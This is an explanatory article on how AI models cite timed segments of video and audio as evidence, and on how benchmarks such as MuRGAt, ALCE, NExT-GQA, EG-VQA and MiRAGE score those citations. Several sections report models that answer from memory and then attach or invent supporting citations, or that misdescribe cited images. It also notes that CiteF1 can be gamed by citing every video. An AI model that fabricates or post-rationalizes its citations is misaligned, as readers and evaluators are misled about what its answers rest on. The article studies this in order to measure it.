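# Fact-Level Multimodal Attribution and How It Is Measured

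## What a citation to a recording or a chart must establish

In fact-level multimodal attribution, an AI model cites its evidence for each fact it states about a recording, a chart or a mixture of media. A multimodal model takes in pictures, sound or video as well as text, and a modality is the kind of signal that carries a piece of evidence. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a strict version of the task, called MuRGAt, in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*. They require the model to name the modality and the seconds in which the evidence appears, then score whether the evidence is there.

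In a simplified version of one of their examples, a narrator in a lecture video talks over a graph of forces. A student asks a model whether, according to the lecture, a positive value on the graph stands for attraction. The model answers that the lecture treats repulsive forces as positive (audio, 0:42-0:46; visual, 0:45), so a positive value does not stand for attraction.

To check this, the student plays four seconds of audio and listens for the convention. Then she pauses the video at 0:45 and looks for it on the graph, perhaps in an axis label. She asks whether what she heard and saw would settle the point for someone who knew nothing else about the lecture. The second half of the answer has no citation and needs none, because it draws a conclusion that she can check by reasoning. All this takes well under a minute. Without the timestamps, she would have to sit through the lecture again.

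Attribution is the link between a statement in the answer and the evidence that supports it. The bracketed "(audio, 0:42-0:46)" is a segment citation, which names a modality and a time or time range. The student was testing for entailment, which means that the evidence alone is enough to establish the statement. If she remembers the sign convention from a textbook, she can't rely on that memory. Researchers who want to score thousands of answers can't have a student check each one, so they use a judge model, a second model that decides whether a claim can be checked at all and whether the evidence supports it.

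### Correct, cited, supported, used

An answer can be correct, it can have citations, the citations can support it, and the model can have used the cited evidence to reach it. Model outputs often have some of these four properties without the others. People tend to treat the four as one because a careful human report usually has them all.

Correctness is the weakest guide to the rest, because a model can often get an answer right with little or no evidence. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EvaOmni*, tried this on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound that Wan and colleagues also use. The models they tried got 14.4% of the questions right from the wording of the question and its options, with no video or audio at all. (The figure depends on which models one tries, as they point out.)

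They then built their own benchmark of 1,027 questions, in which a model must return an answer and the time ranges of the evidence in the sound and in the picture. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 79.4% correctly but scored only 35.1% on their strict measure of location, against 94.3% for human experts. That measure gives zero for a wrong answer. For a right answer, it takes the overlap between the model's time ranges and those that experts marked, in whichever modality the model located worse. A lenient measure, which counts any overlap as a hit, gave the same model 70.8%. Dividing both scores by the accuracy shows that, on the questions it got right, the model touched about nine tenths of the marked evidence, but its ranges in the weaker modality overlapped the experts' by only about 44% on average. So the model mostly found roughly the right times but mostly got the boundaries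 wrong, which is a milder fault than the gap between 35.1% and 94.3% suggests.

An answer can also be fully supported by its source and still be false. If the lecturer had the sign backwards, a model that repeated the mistake with accurate timestamps would pass every citation test. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) deliberately left the truth of the source out of their definition of attribution, which most later work follows, and suggested using other measures for source quality.

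A single combined citation score can hide whether a model leaves citations out or gives bad ones, and a developer would fix these faults differently. Wan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Video-MMMU, a set of questions about instructional videos full of figures and graphs. When asked to cite, both models had an accuracy of 86.0%, but Pro scored 41.8 on the combined citation score and Flash scored 56.9. Pro fell behind because it cited evidence for only 63.4% of the sentences that needed it, compared with 88.2% for Flash. Where Pro did cite, its citations were slightly better than Flash's (67.3 against 64.5). Wan and colleagues take Pro's lower combined score as a sign that stronger models answer from memory and invent the supporting citations, but their own breakdown doesn't really support that.

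The hardest property to see is whether the model used the source it cited. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its training and then found a document that agreed. The reader sees the same sentence and citation either way. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to change the input and observe the effect. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) pasted four words of a model's answer about Heath Ledger into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model moved its citation to that summary. Most citation scores, including MuRGAt's, measure only whether the source supports the claim.

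### Where the measures come from

Researchers worked out nearly all of these measures on text, between 2021 and 2023.

Rashkin and colleagues supplied the basic test, which they called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to the source passages *P* that a system offers for it if an ordinary hearer would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the source doesn't give his age at the time. Entailment in this sense allows small steps of arithmetic and common sense, and people can disagree about how small they have to be.

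*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) expresses the test as two proportions. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Both are needed because a system could achieve high recall by attaching so many pages to each sentence that the citations would be useless. Human annotators applied the two measures to four search engines in early 2023 (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat), using 1,450 queries for each. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Responses that people found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

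Human annotation is slow, and others cannot repeat it exactly. A month later, *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark to score citations automatically. ALCE replaced the annotators with an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Bing Chat cited whole web pages, but ALCE had systems cite 100-word passages, partly because people can verify short passages more easily. Citing a segment of a recording applies the same idea.

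ALCE scores correctness and citation quality separately because a system can do well on one and poorly on the other. A system that copies the first two sentences of the top search result and cites that result gets almost perfect citation scores but leaves much of the question unanswered. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer from memory and attached the best-matching passages afterwards. On one set of factual questions, its correctness was only slightly lower than when it was given the passages first (38.3 against 40.4), but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 26.7.

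Both groups worked sentence by sentence, which causes problems when a sentence contains more than one claim. Liu and colleagues noted this problem in sentences like "Cups can be made of glass[1] or plastic[2]", where each claim has its own source, but left it to future work. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) addressed it by breaking text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. Human annotators checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia this way, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single yes-or-no verdict on such a sentence would misjudge some of its facts.

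FActScore checks every fact against Wikipedia, whatever the answer cites, so it doesn't score citations. But Min and colleagues examined the citations in biographies written by PerplexityAI, a search-backed system. It cited sources for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers would have gained nothing by trusting the cited sentences more.

The models in these studies are long obsolete, but the measures are still in use. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), on systems that search the web and write long reports, calls citation recall the standard metric for citation quality. Citations also still often fail to support the claims they accompany. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that the links in reports by leading models worked more than 94% of the time and led to relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the cited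 page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality. Some of the variation probably comes from the judging, since Onweller and colleagues count a claim as unsupported whenever the source leaves it uncertain.

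### What changes with recordings

The model has to find when the evidence in a recording starts and ends, whereas the boundaries of a text passage are visible. Wan and colleagues describe a clip in which a singer introduces a song. One model cited the introduction as 0:06-0:07 and passed. Another cited it as 0:06 and failed, because the words take about a second and a half and 0:06 covers only the start of them. Citing only half of the relevant sentence would be odd in text, but citing only part of the evidence is a common error with recordings, as is citing far more than the evidence takes up.

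A recording also carries picture and sound at once, so the time "0:45" doesn't tell the student which part of the lecture to attend to. Some claims need both. If the narrator says "this curve is the repulsive one" while pointing, the sound gives the property and the picture shows which curve has it. A chart supports a claim only after somebody has looked at it and interpreted its axes, colours and signs.

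ALCE's entailment model reads text, so it could judge a recording only through a transcript or a written description, and a transcript of the lecture would omit the graph. The judge has to process video and audio directly, which greatly narrows the choice of models. For the step that tests evidence, Wan and colleagues did not use GPT-5.2, which did not natively accept video and audio streams. They also tested Qwen3-Omni, which accepts both, but it matched human verdicts much less well than Gemini models did.

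The other obstacle is the amount of material to judge. ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence into one text and judges them together. In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) built a related evaluation for answers that cite whole videos. They consider judging them together infeasible with several long recordings, and when they adapted ALCE and two similar text measures to video, the results agreed poorly with human judgments. Citing segments eases the problem somewhat because the judge examines seconds of material rather than what might be hours.

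The MuRGAt evaluation follows roughly the student's procedure, in this order:

1. A judge model picks out the verifiable claims, meaning the sentences that someone could check by watching or listening, and sets reasoning steps aside.
2. A count shows how many of those sentences carry at least one citation.
3. A model rewrites each cited sentence so that it makes sense by itself, then splits it into atomic facts, which keep the sentence's citations.
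4. A judge model examines the cited segments and decides whether together they entail each fact, and which of them the fact needs.
5. A formula combines the results into one number, the MuRGAt-Score.

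## Why citing a whole video or document is too coarse

In much of the work on multimodal citation, the model gives a source-level citation, which names a whole video, image, figure or passage, and doesn't have to specify a modality or a time. The judge then checks whether any part of that source supports the claim.

Suppose an engineer says, 7:12 into a ten-minute recording of a council meeting, that the bridge will reopen in March. A resident asks a model what the engineer said about the bridge, and the model answers that it will reopen in March. The model could cite the whole recording, as (video 3), or just the four seconds in which the engineer says this, as (audio, 7:12-7:16).

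To check the segment citation, the resident listens to four seconds. To check the source-level citation, she starts at the beginning and reaches the remark after more than seven minutes. If the engineer never made the remark, she has to sit through all ten minutes to be sure, which is 150 times as long as the segment. False claims therefore take the longest to check, although catching them is the main reason to have citations. A searchable transcript would help, but only with speech. (A failed segment citation, for its part, shows only that the evidence isn't at that time. The engineer might still have said it elsewhere.)

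A source-level citation can also pass when the model is wrong about the evidence. The model may have missed the engineer's remark and misread a slide at 1:30 that gives March as the month of a budget vote. The claim is still true and the video supports it, so the citation passes. If the model had to name a modality and a time, it would probably cite (visual, 1:30) and fail. It would also fail if it found the right moment but attributed the remark to the visuals, which show only the engineer at a microphone.

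A resident who just wants to know about the bridge may not care, but a developer who sees only source-level scores won't be warned that a model misreads slides and will eventually say something false. The modality also affects how much to trust a claim. If a news report is cited as evidence that thousands of people marched, it matters whether the reporter said so or the footage shows them.

A judge with the whole video can catch some timing errors. If the model writes that the engineer spoke before the vote, but she spoke after it, the judge can reject the claim because the order is part of it. The judge can't check the location of the evidence, however, because the answer doesn't give one.

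Long sources are also difficult for automatic judges to check. Martin and colleagues developed MiRAGE to evaluate answers that cite whole videos. When they tested judge models for it, they sampled one frame every two seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. At that rate, a ten-minute video yields 300 frames, and a caption that stays on screen for four seconds appears in two of them.

### Choosing among five documents

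In two benchmarks for documents and images, a model may have to do very little to cite a source. *MCiteBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 questions about 1,749 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Two thousand come from exchanges in which the paper's authors answered a reviewer's question by pointing to particular figures, tables or passages. GPT-4o wrote the other thousand from selected parts of the papers. The model being tested receives a question and five items from the paper, at least one of which contains the evidence, and cites items by label. Most questions have only one correct item, and on those a model that cited one item at random would be right a fifth of the time.

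MCiteBench has one score for whether the cited items support the answer's sentences and another for whether the model cited exactly the items that annotators had marked. On the reviewers' questions with a single correct item, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 84.2 on the first and 24.5 on the second. An answer fails the exact match if it cites the right figure and also a passage supporting a side remark, so the lower score doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's citations were wrong. On a third score, which credits partial overlap, GPT-4o got 56.8, roughly what a model would get by citing the right item along with one or two others.

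MCiteBench counts a figure with six panels as one source, according to the paper's limitations section. If the evidence is in panel (b), a citation to the whole figure gets full marks, and the reader has to find the panel.

*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2025) uses questions that people posted on Reddit with a picture, such as what a metal gear assembly is for. The dataset has about 157,000 question-and-answer pairs, and human annotators checked 1,000 of them for the test set. A search component looks through 2.5 million passages and images, and in the main experiments it gives the top five to the model, which cites them by number. The search is hard, but the model is again choosing its citations from five items. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MULTATTNATTRIB*, criticize both benchmarks, arguing that picking from a small pool isn't the same as locating evidence.

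The MAVIS results also suggest that models can misrepresent the sources they cite. The judge scores each cited document against the sentence that cites it, giving 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. When the five documents mixed text and images, four models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 71.9% for the passages they cited but 26.8% for the images. Song and colleagues then had the models describe each document before seeing the question, and the image score rose to 56.0%. They take this to mean that the models had been inventing image content to suit the question. A reader who opens one of these images can tell that something is wrong, but not which part of the image the model misread.

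### Articles written from several videos

*WIKIVIDEO* (Martin, Kriz et al., 2025) sets a larger task, in which a system writes a Wikipedia-style article about a news event from several videos of it. The first version had 52 events and 398 videos. *Findings of the MAGMaR 2026 Shared Task* (Martin, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a later count of 57 events with about seven videos each.

To build the dataset, the WikiVideo team split the opening section of each event's Wikipedia article into atomic facts. For each video of the event, annotators then marked whether the picture, the on-screen text or the sound supported each fact, or whether nothing did. Each event has an average of 51 facts and 7.65 videos, which makes about 390 pairs of fact and video to judge. In a pilot, the annotators' agreement coefficient was 0.767, where 1 is perfect. Finally, three of the authors rewrote each opening section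 to contain only what the videos supported.

On average, on-screen text supported 28.5 facts per event, sound supported 25.0, and the rest of the picture supported 18.3. These add up to 71.8, more than the average of 51 facts per event, so many facts had more than one kind of support. The annotators recorded which modality supported each fact but not when the support appeared, and a segment citation needs both.

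MiRAGE scores articles of this kind with two numbers, InfoF1 for the information and CiteF1 for the citations. Both work on atomic facts. Let *F* be the facts in the system's article *A*, and let *G* be a set of reference facts that people have written about the event. Let *s*(*f*, *X*) be a judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how strongly *X* supports the fact *f*. InfoF1 is the harmonic mean of these two averages:

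InfoP = (1/|*F*|) Σ *s*(*f*, *R*), summed over the facts *f* in *F*

InfoR = (1/|*G*|) Σ *s*(*g*, *A*), summed over the facts *g* in *G*

Here *R* is the evidence about the event, either the relevant videos or a text that stands in for them. InfoP measures how much of the article is true to the evidence, and InfoR measures how much of the reference the article covers, but neither metric takes the citations into account.

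CiteF1 is the harmonic mean of two further averages:

CiteP = (1/|*F*|) Σ *s*(*f*, *D*<sub>*f*</sub>), summed over the facts *f* in *F*

CiteR = (1/|*G*|) Σ max<sub>*d*</sub> max<sub>*t*</sub> *s*(*g*, *t*), summed over the facts *g* in *G*

In CiteP, *D*<sub>*f*</sub> is the set of documents (videos, images, audio clips or passages) that the fact's original sentence cites, so CiteP is the average support that a fact gets from its sentence's citations. In CiteR, *d* runs over the documents that contain the reference fact *g*, and *t* runs over the article's sentences that cite *d*. A reference fact counts in full if some sentence in the article states it and cites a document that contains it.

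If an article yields four facts and the cited videos support three of them, CiteP is 0.75. If the reference has five facts and the article states three of them with a correct video attached, CiteR is 0.6, and CiteF1 is about 0.67.

"Citation precision" means different things in different papers. In MiRAGE, it is the share of facts supported by their citations, which is close to what Liu and colleagues and MuRGAt call citation recall. MiRAGE has no equivalent of their citation precision, which falls when a model adds citations it doesn't need.

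In fact, extra citations can't lower either half of CiteF1. Because a judge can't easily take in several long videos at once, the working version of CiteP compares the fact with each cited video separately and keeps the highest score. One more video can only leave that maximum where it is or raise it, and the same goes for the two maxima in CiteR. A system could cite all seven videos after every sentence and lose nothing. It might even gain from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly approved one unsupported pair in ten, and its errors were independent, an unsupported fact with seven citations would pass about half the time. (Segment citation doesn't remove this problem by itself, since MuRGAt has no penalty for wide time ranges.)

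The same shortcut causes problems for facts that need two videos. If one video gives a death toll of 20 and a later one gives 40, neither alone supports the claim that the toll doubled.

MiRAGE's formulas don't include time or modality, so they can't show whether the model found the evidence within the video. CiteF1 does catch missing citations and citations to the wrong video. In the MAGMaR shared task, where research teams wrote articles from the same sets of videos, the entry CRAFT-01 had an InfoP of 0.695 but a CiteP of 0.065. Most of what it wrote was accurate, but almost none of its citations supported it.

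### When naming the video is enough

The best argument for source-level citation is that finding the right video can take most of the effort. For the retrieval half of the MAGMaR task, the organisers mixed 90 relevant videos with 109,724 others. A baseline that represented each request as a single vector and searched for videos with similar vectors got 9.6% of the relevant videos into its top ten, compared with 77.3% for the best entry.

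WikiVideo's clips last about 80 seconds on average. If the whole collection had the same average length, it would take about 100 days to watch. Citing the right video reduces this to about 80 seconds, and citing a four-second segment saves at most another 75 seconds or so. That second saving is small compared with the first, and much smaller than the saving in the ten-minute council meeting.

Some claims also have no segment to cite. The claim that an engineer never mentioned the cost of a bridge depends on the whole recording. So does the claim that a crowd grew steadily through the evening, although a few well-chosen moments might convince most people.

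The argument from computing power is more mixed. Judging long videos directly takes a lot of it. In the WikiVideo experiments, Martin and colleagues had trouble processing a single video of more than five minutes at one frame per second, even with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. MiRAGE offers a less demanding method. Once annotators have listed the facts in each video, a judge can compare the article's facts with that list without opening the video. But the lists are incomplete, so a system loses marks for a true fact that the annotators left out. Martin and colleagues accept that this is a real flaw in a measure of citations, and recommend this method only for quick checks or when computing power is short.

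Segment citations make direct judging easier, but they make annotation more work if the benchmark needs people to mark the correct times in advance. Source-level citation seems reasonable for a large collection of short clips, but for lectures, meetings and other long recordings, it leaves the reader too much to search.

### Whether newer systems keep the time

Several systems in the MAGMaR task found evidence by time and then dealt with the times in different ways.

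*TRACE* (Yan, Gorugantu and colleagues, 2026) builds a timeline of the on-screen text and visible objects in each video. A language model picks the relevant moments from the timeline, and a second model looks at those frames and writes the claims. On the task's validation set, the pipeline scored 0.628 on CiteR, compared with 0.440 for a model without this guidance, so finding the right moments seems to help a system cite the right videos. But when TRACE merges matching claims from different videos, it attaches only the list of videos, so readers don't see the times that guided the writing.

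The system in *MARQUIS* (Chakraborty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its first stage finds the videos, and its second extracts short claims from them, each recorded with a video identifier, a kind of source and usually a time range. For example, one record attributes the claim that more than 50 people had been rescued in western Alaska to on-screen text between 0 and 3 seconds. A third stage writes the article from these records without processing the videos again. It is instructed to cite the video and time range for every piece of information, and a later editing step must keep all of these citations.

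MARQUIS is therefore designed to put timestamps in the final article, but the required format has no place for the modality, so the article doesn't show that the Alaska figure came from on-screen text. Timestamps can also be missing, because the versions that human judges liked best wrote articles from question-and-answer pairs, which always record the source videos but include a time only when one is available. Chakraborty and colleagues also note that most of the videos are under a minute long, so their system rarely needed to search within one.

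They don't report how often the timestamps in finished articles are present or correct. The task scored citations with MiRAGE, which checks only the video, so an article would get the same citation score with invented timestamps as with accurate ones.

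## How benchmarks for timed citations are built

To catch invented timestamps, a benchmark must check whether the evidence is at the cited time. In one design, people mark beforehand where the evidence for each answer is in the recordings, and a program compares the model's time ranges with theirs. In the other, a judge examines the seconds the model cites, without marked evidence. This citation score is reference-free, meaning it depends only on the answer and its sources.

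### Marking the moment in advance

In *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, Xiao, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark NExT-GQA by adding times to an existing set of multiple-choice questions about short videos. They kept the questions about causes and the order of events but dropped descriptive ones, such as where a scene takes place, because the evidence for those is often visible for almost the whole video.

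Thirty annotators spent about two months marking the times. At least two people marked each question, and a further check settled the final range. This produced 10,531 segments for 8,911 questions about 1,557 videos. The average segment lasts about 7 seconds in a video of about 40 seconds, and roughly 90% of the questions have only one segment.

The segment a model must find is sometimes different from the one the question describes. If the question is why a baby cried, the evidence is the fall that came before the crying, so finding only the crying isn't enough.

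The usual way to compare a cited range with a marked one is temporal intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two ranges divided by the total time they cover. In the council meeting, the engineer's remark about the bridge runs from 7:12 to 7:16. If a model cites 6:30 to 8:30, the overlap is 4 seconds and the total is 120 seconds, so the IoU is 4/120, or about 0.03.

Xiao and colleagues also use intersection over prediction (IoP), which divides the overlap by the length of the cited range alone. The two measures treat short citations very differently:

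| Cited range | IoU | IoP |
|---|---|---|
| 7:12–7:16 (exact) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6:30–8:30 (far too long) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 7:14–7:18 (two seconds late) | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7:13–7:14 (one second of the remark) | 0.25 | 1.00 |

NExT-GQA includes intersection over prediction (IoP) because a single frame can be enough to answer a question, and a model that finds that frame shouldn't lose marks for leaving out the rest of the event. This makes sense for visual evidence, the only kind NExT-GQA covers, but it works badly for speech. If an engineer in a video says that a bridge will reopen in March, a citation of one second of that sentence gets full marks for IoP, even though nobody could learn from that second alone that the bridge will reopen in March.

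According to *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026), the benchmark's main score counts a question as passed only if the answer is correct and the IoP is at least 0.5. In the original experiments, the best model answered 69% of the questions correctly but located the evidence for only 16% of those correct answers. People answered 93% correctly and located the evidence for most of those answers. Models can answer correctly without locating the evidence partly because the questions contain many clues. On the set that NExT-GQA extends, a language model trained only on the questions and answers, without video, got 49.3% right, compared with 63.2% for a leading video model.

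Newer systems score higher. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports 32.1% on the main score and an average IoU of 31.4 out of 100. But the marked segments fill about a fifth of their videos on average, so a system that always cited the whole video would have an average IoU of around 20. Citing the whole ten-minute council meeting would score less than 1. An average IoU therefore means little without knowing how long the videos are.

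### Marking the modality

NExT-GQA records times but not modalities, and *OmniVideoBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the reverse. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 628 videos, which last from a few seconds to about half an hour. Each question comes with a chain of reasoning steps, 5.68 on average, and each step records a modality, a piece of evidence and the inference drawn from it. Each step is limited to one modality and one small piece of evidence, such as a spoken sentence or an action. About 54% of the steps rely on the picture and 46% on the sound.

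One question is what a young man would have done if Steven hadn't stopped him. The first step in answering it is to identify Steven from the sound, when somebody addresses him by name. The second step also uses the sound, when Steven asks the young man for a word in the kitchen. The third uses the picture, where a ring box and the young man's serious expression suggest that he was about to surprise his girlfriend.

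The team tried to ensure that the questions required both picture and sound. Annotators chose videos without subtitles, since a model could read those instead of listening, and wrote about 2,500 questions. The team then removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from the picture or the sound alone, which left about 1,500. A text-only model, DeepSeek-V3.1, helped them find questions that could be answered from common knowledge or clues in the wording. Removing these left 1,103, and a final round of human checks left 1,000. The filtering seems to have worked, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in the first filter. It got 41.5% right with sound and 31.3% without, compared with 25% for guessing.

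The steps in the reasoning chains don't include times, and the published scores use only the final answer. A developer could compare a model's reasoning with the chains to find out whether the model missed something in the sound or the picture, but couldn't use the chains to check a timestamp. EvaOmni allows that check because experts marked its time ranges for both sound and picture.

### Starting from the evidence

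*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved much of the human time needed to find evidence for thousands of questions by starting with the evidence and writing questions to fit it. It took 2,067 videos from three existing collections in which people had already divided each video into timed events with short descriptions. For example, an 88-second video about making a lemon battery has five events, including "Roll the lemons" at 30–34 seconds and "Connect the positive to LED" at 76–85 seconds. Annotators corrected the times and descriptions against the videos and removed videos in which too little happened.

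GPT-4o then wrote the questions and answers from each video's title and list of events, without seeing the video. The questions cover what happens, in what order, why, and what would have happened if something had been different. For each answer, GPT-4o also had to choose the supporting events and copy their times and descriptions word for word. The team tested the prompts on a subset of the videos, looked for questions answerable without the video, and revised the prompts until such questions became rare.

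The result is 11,838 questions with an average of 2.27 evidence segments each. Of these, 2,889 questions about 336 videos form the test set, and the rest are for training. None of the questions have answer options, unlike those in NExT-GQA, so guessing is much harder. One open model's answer score fell from 28.0% to 4.4% when the team withheld the video.

The segments average 34.4 seconds in videos of about three minutes. Even with a perfect citation, the reader may therefore have to watch half a minute of video, compared with four seconds in the lecture and council examples.

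Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked every question. Each model scored the question out of 30, with up to 10 points each for whether the question was reasonable, whether the answer was correct and whether the evidence supported the answer. A question needed 25 points to pass. If only one model passed it, a person decided. The models worked from the same list of events as GPT-4o, so they couldn't catch mistakes in the list itself.

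For that reason, the most informative check is the last one, in which annotators watched the original videos for a random sample of 1,000 questions. They found 932 valid, corrected small faults in 24, and removed the other 44 for problems such as a video that didn't answer the question or evidence that didn't justify the answer. If the questions outside the sample are about as good, about 480 faulty ones remain in the dataset. That probably doesn't matter much when two models' scores are far apart.

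A more serious problem is that the annotators checked whether the marked evidence supported the answer, but not whether other parts of the video also supported it. GPT-4o could choose evidence only from the listed events, so an unlisted moment could not be marked as evidence. The evidence also has no modality label.

### Matching by time and meaning

In the EG-VQA test, a model first lists its evidence, with a time range and a short description for each item, then reasons and answers. The metric, EG-F1, compares this list with the marked one. The model's list has *p* items and the marked list has *g*.

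1. For every pair of one item from each list, the program computes the temporal IoU and the similarity of the two descriptions. To measure similarity, it turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
2. It discards every pair that falls below a threshold for time or a threshold for meaning.
3. It matches the remaining items one to one, choosing the combination with the highest total of IoU multiplied by similarity.
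4. It counts the matches, *M*. Precision is *M*/*p*, recall is *M*/*g*, and EG-F1 is their harmonic mean.

Suppose a question asks what would have happened to the lemon battery without the copper wire. The marked evidence is the insertion of the wire and paper clips at 34–53 seconds and the connection to the LED at 76–85 seconds. A model lists three items:

- The first covers the insertion at 36–50 seconds. Its IoU with the marked event is 14/19, or 0.74, and its description has a similarity of 0.8.
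- The second covers the LED at 60–88 seconds. Its IoU is 9/28, or 0.32, and its similarity is 0.6.
- The third is the rolling of the lemons at 30–34 seconds, which overlaps neither marked event.

With thresholds of 0.3 for time and 0.5 for meaning, two items match. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and EG-F1 is 0.8. If the threshold for meaning rises to 0.75, the LED item no longer matches, and EG-F1 drops to 0.4. Raising the time threshold to 0.5 as well leaves EG-F1 at 0.4. Huang and colleagues average the results for these three settings, which gives the model about 0.53.

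The double threshold catches models that misdescribe an event at the right time or place a correctly described event at the wrong time. One-to-one matching stops a model from getting credit twice for the same event, but it can also be unfair. If a model splits the insertion into 34–43 and 43–53 seconds, its two items together cover exactly the right 19 seconds, but only one of them can match.

Scores at the stricter settings seem to depend heavily on wording. Three people answered 200 of the test questions in the same format as the models. They averaged 84.6 at the loosest setting, but only 47.7 when the threshold for meaning rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and the time threshold stayed the same. Raising the time threshold as well lowered their average to 36.7. They probably didn't misunderstand that many events, but described them in different words from a caption as terse as "Roll the lemons". The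 models score far below people at every setting, but it is fairer to compare them with the human score than with 100.

### Judging whatever the model cites

NExT-GQA and EG-VQA link evidence to the answer as a whole. MuRGAt requires evidence for each sentence of the model's reasoning. That evidence is nearly impossible to mark in advance because nobody knows which sentences a model will write.

In the task Wan and colleagues define, a model receives multimodal inputs *I* and a question *Q*, and writes a response of sentences *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Every sentence *r*<sub>*i*</sub> that can be checked against *I* must have a set of segment citations *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the cited segments must entail the sentence's claims.

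The definition doesn't refer to a correct segment, so two models could cite completely different parts of a video and both get full marks. The model also has to identify what needs evidence, whereas in the older task of temporal grounding, the prompt describes an event and the model only has to find it.

Wan and colleagues took their questions from WorldSense and Video-MMMU because they wanted questions that require both sight and hearing, and more than simple observation. WorldSense has real-world videos, from 15 seconds to about 11 minutes long, with speech, music and other sounds. Its questions are mostly about recognising what happens. Video-MMMU has instructional videos, and its questions require a model to follow an explanation. Using both datasets shows whether a model that cites well when describing a scene can also do so when working through a technical problem.

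WorldSense may be a weak test of whether a model can choose which modality to cite, though. Qwen3-VL-Instruct, which can't process sound, answered 50% of Wan and colleagues' WorldSense questions correctly, compared with 57% for a related model that can. When the picture is enough to answer a question, a model can cite only the picture and never has to choose between picture and sound. *OmniVideoBench* makes a similar criticism of WorldSense, and its own filter, which removes questions that need only one modality, would have excluded many of these.

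Wan and colleagues drew two non-overlapping samples of questions from these sets. For human annotation, they took ten questions from each set and collected answers from four models, which gave 80 responses. For the automatic tests, they took another 100 questions. They don't say whether this means 100 in total or 100 from each set, but it is probably 100 from each, because some models have accuracies such as 53.0%, which is impossible with 50 questions per set. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a difference of one or two points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

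The prompt tells the model to rely only on the video and its sound, to reason step by step and then to give the letter of its answer. It also sets rules for citations:

- Every sentence with a factual claim or observation must end with a citation in parentheses.
- The citation must name the modality, either "visual" or "audio", followed by a time or a range in minutes and seconds.
- If a sentence needs more than one piece of evidence, the citations go in the same parentheses with a semicolon between them, as in (visual, 0:12; audio, 0:12-0:14).
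- The sentence itself must not contain a numeric timestamp, although it may use phrases like "towards the end".

The last rule keeps the claim separate from its citation. If a sentence included the time, as in "At 0:12, a man points," the time would be part of the claim, and the judge would have to check it as another fact.

The fixed format lets a program find the citations and cut out the right segments, but it loses some detail. It has only two modalities, so a chart, a line of on-screen text and a gesture all count as visual. Times are in whole seconds, which is coarse for a remark that lasts a second and a half. Because citations go at the end of the sentence, a reader can't always tell which part each one supports. The score also depends partly on how well a model follows instructions. For example, one of the models, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, often failed to write valid timestamps.

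### What each design misses

Once people have marked the evidence, comparing time ranges takes very little computation and gives the same result each time. EG-VQA needs a judge model for its open-ended answers, but not for the times. MuRGAt doesn't require people to mark the evidence, but a judge model has to examine the cited video or sound for every fact in every response, and the human-annotated responses contained about 26 facts each. If the company that runs the judge model withdraws or changes it, later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

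Scoring citations against marked evidence penalises models for citing valid evidence that nobody marked. Suppose the chair of the council meeting sums up at 9:40 and repeats that the bridge will reopen in March. If the annotators marked only the engineer's remark, a model that cites the chair gets an IoU of zero, although its citation is just as easy to check. Marking both remarks doesn't fully solve the problem, because EG-F1 would then treat them as two pieces of evidence to find, and a model that cited only one would lose half its recall. IoP doesn't help either. It doesn't penalise a citation for being shorter than the marked evidence, but it still gives zero to a citation that falls outside it.

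A judge can accept the chair's remark, but the score then depends on the judge's accuracy. The best judge that Wan and colleagues tried had an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100 when measured against human verdicts on whether cited segments support a fact. A judge may also share weaknesses with the model it is judging. If both misread the same kind of graph, the judge will accept the false claim. Evidence that people marked by watching the video doesn't depend on any model's ability to interpret what it shows.

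The reference-free design has another weakness, which I think gets too little attention: it doesn't check whether the cited evidence matters to the question.

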